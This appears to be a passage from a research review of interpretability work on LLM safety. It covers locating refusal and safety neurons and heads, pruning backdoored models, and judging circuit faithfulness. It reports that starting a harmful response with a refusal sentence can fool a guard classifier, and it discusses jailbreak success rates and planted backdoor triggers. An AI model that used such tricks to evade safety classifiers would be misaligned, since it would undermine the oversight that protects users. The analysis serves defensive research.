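Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, ran the missing search over MLP neurons, though for a different behaviour. They studied guard models, which read a prompt and a response and decide whether the response is harmful. In the training data for one of them, WildGuard-7B, no refusal of a harmful prompt is labelled "harmful". The guard seems to have learned that refusals are safe. When a harmful response began with a sentence such as "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request", the guard often judged it safe.

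They inserted each of three such sentences separately into 282 harmful responses and counted a failure if any of them changed a correct verdict. The failure rate was 37.7% with the sentence at the start of the response, and 0.7% with unrelated sentences.

Feng and colleagues adapted SafeSeek's masks to remove this shortcut. They used one mask instead of two, and trained the removed units to reproduce the shortcut on their own while the remaining units gave correct verdicts. The same set of units therefore had to pass both a removal test and an isolation test, which may be why their sets are much larger than SafeSeek's. A neuron here is a hidden value of an MLP.

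| Units removed | Share removed (%) | Failures, sentence at start / middle / end (%) | Harmful responses caught, no sentence added (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 37.7 / 18.9 / 19.6 | 67.4 | 75.9 |
| MLP neurons | 15.4 | 0.0 / 0.7 / 3.9 | 30.1 | 41.6 |
| Heads | 11.0 | 16.0 / 7.5 / 7.1 | 69.9 | 76.5 |
| Heads and MLP neurons | 0.5 of heads, 8.6 of neurons | 2.9 / 1.8 / 1.4 | 72.0 | 76.3 |

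F1 combines the share of harmful responses the guard catches with the share of its "harmful" verdicts that are correct. Removing heads did not lower F1 but left more than 40% of the failures at the start of a response. Removing MLP neurons eliminated those failures, but the guard then caught only 85 of the 282 harmful responses. The failure rate counts only responses the guard caught to begin with, so a guard that caught nothing would have a failure rate of zero. The mixed search gave by far the best balance between F1 and failure rate.

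The failure of the search over MLP neurons alone is puzzling, because it could have chosen the same neurons as the mixed search and lacked only the 0.5% of heads. Either those few heads matter a great deal, or the training run found a poor solution. Removing the mixed set's heads and neurons separately would help show which. Feng and colleagues used a single random seed. They varied the size penalty for the mixed search, and F1 hardly changed, but they report only one neuron search.

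Evidence from backdoors also suggests that MLP neurons alone can work. Decnip, the defence by Li and colleagues that scales down selected MLP neurons, greatly reduced attack success rates without modifying attention. Leaving any one of the three MLP matrices out of the pruning generally weakened the defence, while benchmark scores stayed about the same. The bad result in WildGuard may therefore be due more to that search than to a general limitation of MLP neurons.

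### Strengthening units instead of removing them

If heads and neurons contribute different things to refusal, strengthening both should help more than strengthening either alone. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, tested this in six chat models with three sets of units: detection heads, refusal heads and safety neurons. Detection heads attend more to a word that makes a request harmful than to a harmless word in the same position. Refusal heads and safety neurons push the residual stream in the direction that separates refusals from ordinary answers.

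They doubled the output of the top 3% of heads of each kind and multiplied the output of the top 1% of MLP neurons by 1.5. The table gives the percentage of safe responses under two automated jailbreak methods, GCG and ADV-LLM. The heads column combines detection and refusal heads.

| Model | Unchanged | Heads | Neurons | Heads and neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 72 / 14 | 99 / 89 | 96 / 23 | 97 / 27 |
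| Llama-2-7B | 55 / 10 | 87 / 92 | 70 / 44 | 95 / 99 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 / 9 | 86 / 48 | 66 / 12 | 87 / 68 |
| Guanaco-7B | 6 / 10 | 30 / 41 | 22 / 44 | 45 / 71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27 / 3 | 56 / 12 | 88 / 41 | 89 / 43 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53 / 8 | 93 / 19 | 91 / 42 | 100 / 29 |

The combination did best in nine of the twelve cases, but some of its leads are only a point or two, and repeated GCG tests of the same model varied by up to about five points. Two of the three exceptions are large, and both occurred under ADV-LLM. In Llama-3, adding the neurons cut the rate from 89% to 27%, and in Qwen3 the combination reached 29%, compared with 42% for neurons alone. Whether heads or neurons work better alone also depends on the model. Heads did better in Llama-2 and Mistral, and neurons did much better in Qwen2.5.

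Strengthening the heads changed MMLU scores by between +1.2 and −4.1 points. Strengthening the neurons as well changed them by a further +0.8 to −2.5 points. Chu and colleagues don't give MMLU scores for strengthening neurons alone, and the sets of heads and neurons differ in size and in how much they were amplified, so their effects on capability can't be compared directly.

They also tested whether the sets were connected by swapping the detection heads' outputs between matched harmful and harmless prompts and measuring how strongly the refusal heads then pushed towards refusal. In five models, putting the harmless values into the harmful run closed 20% to 35% of the gap between the two runs, and the reverse swap closed 39% to 71%. In Llama-3, the same swaps closed 0.7% and 18%. This suggests that in most of these models the detection heads influence the refusal heads. That influence may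 pass through the safety neurons, but the swap didn't isolate their contribution.

### Pruning without locating a circuit first

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) pruned the models in *ToxScreen*, a collection of about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They removed attention heads, whole MLP layers or single weights, at levels of 10%, 50% and 90%, without searching for a circuit. They expected narrow fine-tuning to leave a backdoor in a small part of the model, so that pruning would destroy the backdoor before it destroyed general ability.

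For backdoors that suppress refusal, the averages at 50% pruning fit this expectation at first sight:

| Units pruned | ASR | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 21% | about 0.58 |
| Half the attention heads | about 10% | 0.43–0.45 |
| Half the MLP layers | about 7% | 0.43–0.45 |
| Half the single weights | about 2% | about 0.30 |

Hughes and colleagues note that pruning half the heads or half the MLP layers left about 75% of the MMLU score. Counting only the part of the score above the 0.25 expected from guessing, 55% to 61% was left. Pruning heads left about 48% of the attack success rate, so the backdoor declined only slightly faster than general ability. The contrast is clearer for MLP layers, where pruning left a third of the attack success rate. But in Llama-3.1-8B, pruning half the MLP layers would remove about 2.8 billion weights, compared with 0.5 billion for half the heads.

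The starting rate of 21% is also low, and the trigger may not account for all of it. Even the models with the strongest refusal-suppressing backdoors complied with up to 45% of harmful requests without the trigger. Pruning could lower the attack success rate by making the models worse at writing any detailed answer, harmful or not.

SafeSeek's head search removed only 3.61% of the heads and cut the attack success rate from 100% to 6.6%, while lowering the MMLU score by 0.7 points. The backdoors and models differ, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that choosing the right heads matters far more than choosing heads over another unit.

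Backdoors that make a model's answers strongly negative behaved differently. Pruning half the heads or MLP layers lowered their average attack success rate from 46% to about 26%, and MMLU fell from 0.58 to about 0.44. The attack success rate and MMLU's margin above chance fell by roughly the same proportion. At 90% pruning, the attack success rate rose to between 61% and 81%, although MMLU had dropped to 0.24, the level of guessing.

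Hughes and colleagues conclude that this backdoor is at least as widely distributed as general ability. The rise at 90% is a reason to doubt this, because a model this damaged may no longer be responding to the trigger. A language model classified each answer as strongly negative or not, and it might have classified broken text as strongly negative. Broken text can't count as compliance with a harmful request, so the same damage could lower the attack success rate for one backdoor and raise it for the other. Testing the pruned models on prompts without the trigger would show how much of the 61% to 81% is due to the backdoor.

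## Stability of the located set and its overlap with general ability

Yu and colleagues trained each SafeSeek mask on 100 prompts. A search with different prompts might return different units, which would matter to a developer who wants to freeze a model's "safety neurons" before retraining it. The located units may also contribute to the model's general ability in ways that a few benchmarks fail to detect.

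### Ten datasets, four methods

*Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests four published methods for finding a "safety region", a part of a model that supposedly controls how it handles harmful requests. It runs each method on ten datasets of harmful requests. If the region is a fixed part of the model, each method should find nearly the same units in all ten runs.

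They also ran each method on ordinary requests and removed the units this identified from each of the ten sets. Overlap here is the number of units in all ten sets divided by the number in at least one. The ranges cover three or four models per method and, for single weights, several thresholds.

| Unit | What the method selects | Overlap | Overlap after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | rows or columns of weight matrices that matter for every harmful request | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
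| Single weight, SNIP score | weights that most affect the loss on refusals | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Single weight, Wanda score | weights that most affect a matrix's output | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| LoRA weight | the largest weights in a safety-trained add-on | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

Zhao and colleagues used the neuron method to remove refusal. The fourth method selects whole layers in two stages. The first stage looks for the layers where the model's internal vectors for harmful and ordinary requests begin to diverge, and it found much the same layers for all ten datasets.

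The second stage scales the weights of a block of layers up or down and counts how often the model refuses harmless requests that sound harmful. The block should end at the layer where this count peaks, or where it is lowest if the weights are scaled down. Li, Su and colleagues could not reproduce the original results, and the peak's location varied between datasets. In Llama 2, the count peaked at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29. So even with the largest units, they could confirm the block's general location but not its boundary.

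They did not test whole heads.

### What the overlap figures mean

An overlap of 0.48 may understate how similar the sets are, because a unit missing from just one dataset's set is not counted as shared. Suppose each of the ten sets has 100 units, 90 common to all and ten unique to that set. The overlap is then 90 / (90 + 100) = 0.47, although any two sets share 90 of their 100 units. If the sets are equal in size, an overlap of 0.48 means that the units common to all ten make up between 48% and 90% of each set.

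The figures for different units are also hard to compare, because overlap tends to rise with the share of units selected. Two random sets that each contain a share p of the units have an expected overlap of about p / (2 − p), which is 0.005 for 1% and 0.11 for 20%. For ten random sets, the expected overlap is close to zero even at 20%, so chance alone can't explain the figures in the table. In Llama-2-7B, though, the SNIP overlap rose from 0.29 for the top 1% of weights to 0.42 for the top 9%, and the Wanda overlap from 0.57 to 0.72.

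The methods select very different shares of units. The LoRA method takes the top 20% of weights, while the neuron method takes the top 1,000 or 2,000 neurons per matrix for each request and keeps only those selected for every request. So the table doesn't show that neurons are more stable than single weights.

Random sets are also too weak a baseline, because Wanda's score depends partly on the weights, which are the same for every prompt. Its ten sets would probably overlap a good deal even if the datasets covered an unrelated topic, such as recipes. Eswar and colleagues' audit showed that a stable Wanda ranking can be a poor one.

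### The most stable neurons also serve ordinary requests

The drop in overlap after subtraction is more informative than the raw overlap. In Llama-2-7B, the overlap between neuron sets fell from 0.62 to 0.16. Before subtraction, 62 of every 100 neurons found on at least one dataset were found on all ten. Subtraction must have removed at least 55 of those 62, since (62 − 55) / (100 − 55) is about 0.16. If it also removed neurons found on only some of the datasets, it must have removed even more of the 62.

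So at least 88% of the neurons that the method found every time were also found for ordinary requests. The same calculation gives at least 82% to 85% for the other three models. This is strong evidence against Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that such neurons serve only safety. It is still compatible with the small capability loss they measured, because a neuron can rank highly on ordinary requests without being necessary for them.

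What remains after subtraction depends heavily on the prompts. Nine of the ten datasets came from the same source and were nearly identical in meaning. For neurons in Llama-3-8B, adding the last of these nine lowered the overlap after subtraction by only 3.3%, which looks like convergence. When Li, Su and colleagues reversed the order and added the dataset from a different source last, the overlap fell by 23.7%. Testing stability by resampling one dataset would therefore overstate it.

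They also built datasets that each covered a single kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime. With the SNIP and Wanda scores, datasets with more similar requests tended to give more similar sets (correlations of 0.51 to 0.77, from only five categories). The correlation was weaker for the neuron method (0.12 to 0.28). The weight scores may therefore partly reflect the topic of the requests rather than how the model refuses them.

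### Instability and usefulness

Li, Su and colleagues caution that the inconsistency they found does not refute the methods' demonstrated effectiveness. A set located on one collection of requests can work on another, as SafeSeek's refusal neurons did, and two very different sets can both work, as Eswar and colleagues found in their audit.

One possible reason is redundancy. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) searched for safety neurons in repeated rounds in ten models that process both images and text. In one Qwen model, the first round confirmed 76 safety neurons, the second 22 more and the third another seven. The paper describes the later ones as backup neurons that the dominant ones had masked. If several neurons can do the same job, small differences between prompts could affect which ones a single round finds.

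A located set can also stay useful after the model has changed. In *NeST*, Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026) select MLP neurons whose activity helps a simple classifier tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, then train only those neurons to restore refusals. They located the neurons in base models and reused them in ten fine-tuned versions, where the average attack success rate fell from 53.8% to 0.8%. The selected neurons can be useful in this way even if training others would have worked too.

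### A backdoor that uses the model's language heads

Li, Su and colleagues found overlap between the units for harmful and ordinary requests. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) found a similar overlap for a backdoor, using whole attention heads as the units. They studied Gaperon, a family of models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Its developers had planted harmless backdoors during pretraining, so that a sequence of three Latin words makes the model switch from English to French or German.

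They located two sets of heads in each model:

1. For the trigger heads, they made fake triggers with the same number of tokens as the real one. They ran the model on a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its average under the real trigger, and measured how much likelier a French or German continuation became.
2. For the language heads, they used no trigger. They ran the model on an English passage, replaced one head's output with its average on passages in the other language, and made the same measurement.
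3. They compared the top ten heads from each list.

The lists shared three to six heads out of ten, an overlap of 0.18 to 0.43, compared with an expected overlap below 0.01 for random lists. Many of the same heads also mattered for Italian and Spanish, for which the developers had planted no trigger, so the heads' role in language is not a by-product of the backdoor.

The shared heads also seem to carry similar information after the trigger and after ordinary text in the same language. Lasnier and colleagues compared the average outputs in these two cases for the head with the strongest overlap in each model. The cosine similarity was between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the smallest model, where it was 0.13. The similarity between French and German outputs was much closer to zero.

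Removing whole heads can damage ordinary language ability as well as the backdoor. When Lasnier and colleagues ablated the shared heads, German continuations became less predictable both after the trigger and after ordinary German text. The loss of ordinary German would not show up on GSM8K, MMLU or HellaSwag, because all three are in English.

In the two larger models, ablating the shared heads had almost no effect on either the backdoor or ordinary ability in French, perhaps because these models were trained on so much French that they had other ways to produce it. Ablation damaged both in German, so it did not separate the backdoor from ordinary ability in either language.

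The ablation covered only the shared heads, so removing the other trigger heads as well might work better. Units smaller than a head might also help, but the similar outputs suggest a limit. If a head produces much the same signal after the trigger as it does for "continue in German", dividing the head won't separate the two. The step that recognises the trigger, in the first quarter of the model, may be a better target.

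Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing parts in the same way. A backdoor that triggers refusal could plausibly reuse the model's refusal heads, since the model already has that behaviour.

### Is SafeSeek's backdoor circuit separate from general ability?

Yu and colleagues draw a much more optimistic conclusion. They say that backdoor circuits are "structurally orthogonal" to the parts of the model responsible for general ability, and they support this with the overlap between their two masks. These are the figures for the refusal backdoor in Llama:

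| Set | Share of all neurons |
|---|---|
| Clean subgraph, which works normally and ignores the trigger | 99.58% |
| Removal set, which is everything outside the clean subgraph | 0.42% |
| Backdoor circuit, which produces the planted refusal on its own | 1.7% |
| Part of the backdoor circuit that lies inside the clean subgraph | 1.70% |

The last two rows are nearly equal, so almost the whole backdoor circuit lies inside the clean subgraph. Yu and colleagues report that the circuit leaves out 98.3% of neurons and the shared part leaves out 98.30%. They take the second figure as a sign that the two sets hardly overlap, but the shared part can't be larger than the circuit, so it would be small in any case. If the circuit and the clean subgraph shared no neurons, the second figure would be 100%.

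The other backdoors show the same pattern. In Qwen, the circuit for the refusal backdoor contains 6.8% of the neurons, and 6.75% of all neurons are in both the circuit and the clean subgraph. For the poetry trigger in Llama, the figures are 8.9% and 8.8%. The clean subgraph contains nearly all the neurons, so a random set would overlap with it about as much, and these figures provide no evidence of separation.

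The removal set is better evidence for Yu and colleagues' view, since ablating it stopped the backdoor with little loss on the benchmarks. But their percentages show that the removal set is not the same as the backdoor circuit, although they treat the two as one. If the whole removal set belonged to the circuit, at most about 1.3% of the neurons could be in both the circuit and the clean subgraph, but they report 1.70%. Allowing for rounding, the circuit and the removal set share at most about 0.05% of all neurons, or roughly 750.

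Both results can hold. A circuit that produces a refusal on its own needs general-purpose neurons to read the prompt and write a grammatical sentence, but breaking one link that ordinary prompts don't use may be enough to stop the backdoor.

This explanation is an interpretation of the published percentages, and it doesn't explain why the clean subgraph fails to produce the planted refusal. If the backdoor circuit lies entirely inside the clean subgraph, the subgraph contains everything needed to produce it. The backdoor may depend on the 750 or so neurons that could be in both the circuit and the removal set. Otherwise, the circuit must behave differently when the other 98% of the neurons are set to zero than when they are running. Yu and colleagues could test the first possibility by putting only the shared neurons back into the clean subgraph and checking whether the backdoor returns.

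### A set that works and the mechanism itself

Saying that a set works means that ablating, keeping or training it has a stated effect, which an experiment can check directly. Calling the set the mechanism is a different claim, that the intact model uses these units, in this way, to produce the behaviour. An isolation test is often taken as evidence for this second claim, but the test changes how the retained units operate.

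Ablating everything outside a circuit replaces the signals that the circuit normally receives, a change that *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls context distortion. A high score may therefore mean only that the circuit works well with the replacement signals.

They tested this on pairs of equally large circuits. For each pair, they checked which circuit had the better faithfulness score, which measures how closely a circuit's predictions match the full model's. They then checked which circuit more often gave the same answer as the intact model on new prompts (or, on one of the tasks, a correct answer). On four tasks in pretrained language models, with replacement values taken from other prompts, the worse circuit had the better score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method used to find the circuits. With zeros as the replacement values,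 as in SafeSeek, the range was 37.6% to 44.1%.

Most of these mistakes were small when the replacements came from other prompts, and the higher-ranked circuit lost one or two percentage points on average. Mistakes could be much larger when the replacements were zeros. In a separate test on completing a sentence with a later year, Geng and colleagues made the circuits by editing a known one. With zeros, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 53.4% of pairs, and in those cases it was 25.5 points worse on average.

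To check the cause, they selected 100 pairs that the score had ranked wrongly and restored some of the intact model's signals, without changing the circuits. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs. They allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, which made success more likely, but each correction had to hold on new prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of replaced connections was enough.

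Their standard for the better circuit also replaces the signals outside the circuit, so it can't show which circuit the intact model uses. It does show that a good score from one isolation test is weak evidence of which circuit that is. This doubt, like the risk that Haider and colleagues described, is much greater for SafeSeek's backdoor circuit than for its removal set.

Several circuits can pass the same test. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) presents two circuits for completing a sentence with the right name. Both have perfect accuracy, but they overlap by only 4.1%. The search deliberately penalised overlap, so ordinary searches may not disagree as much, but the result shows that perfect accuracy isn't enough to identify a single mechanism.

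Whether two circuits appear to be the same can depend on how ties between heads are broken. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained small models to predict the next step of simple logical proofs. They compared a normal model with one that had 75% of its weights fixed at zero. For prompts that both models got right, the overlap between the models' top ten heads was 0.67, which suggests largely the same circuit. But many heads had equal scores, and the program broke ties by choosing the lower-numbered head. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03.

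If 100 heads tie for first place in both models, picking the ten with the lowest index numbers gives two identical lists, even if the models have nothing in common. Sheng and Fu also compared groups of connections and found an overlap of 0.16, about the same as their random baseline. They recommend that researchers state how they extracted a circuit, how they broke ties and what overlap they would expect by chance.

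Low overlap between two separately trained models is less surprising than low overlap within one, because the numbering of heads is arbitrary. Sheng and Fu still found units with a fairly specific effect. In the model with most weights at zero, they ablated the units that belonged to the circuit for a combined proof step but not to the circuits for its simpler parts. Accuracy on the five combined tasks fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94.0%, while accuracy on the simpler ones stayed at 99.5% or higher.
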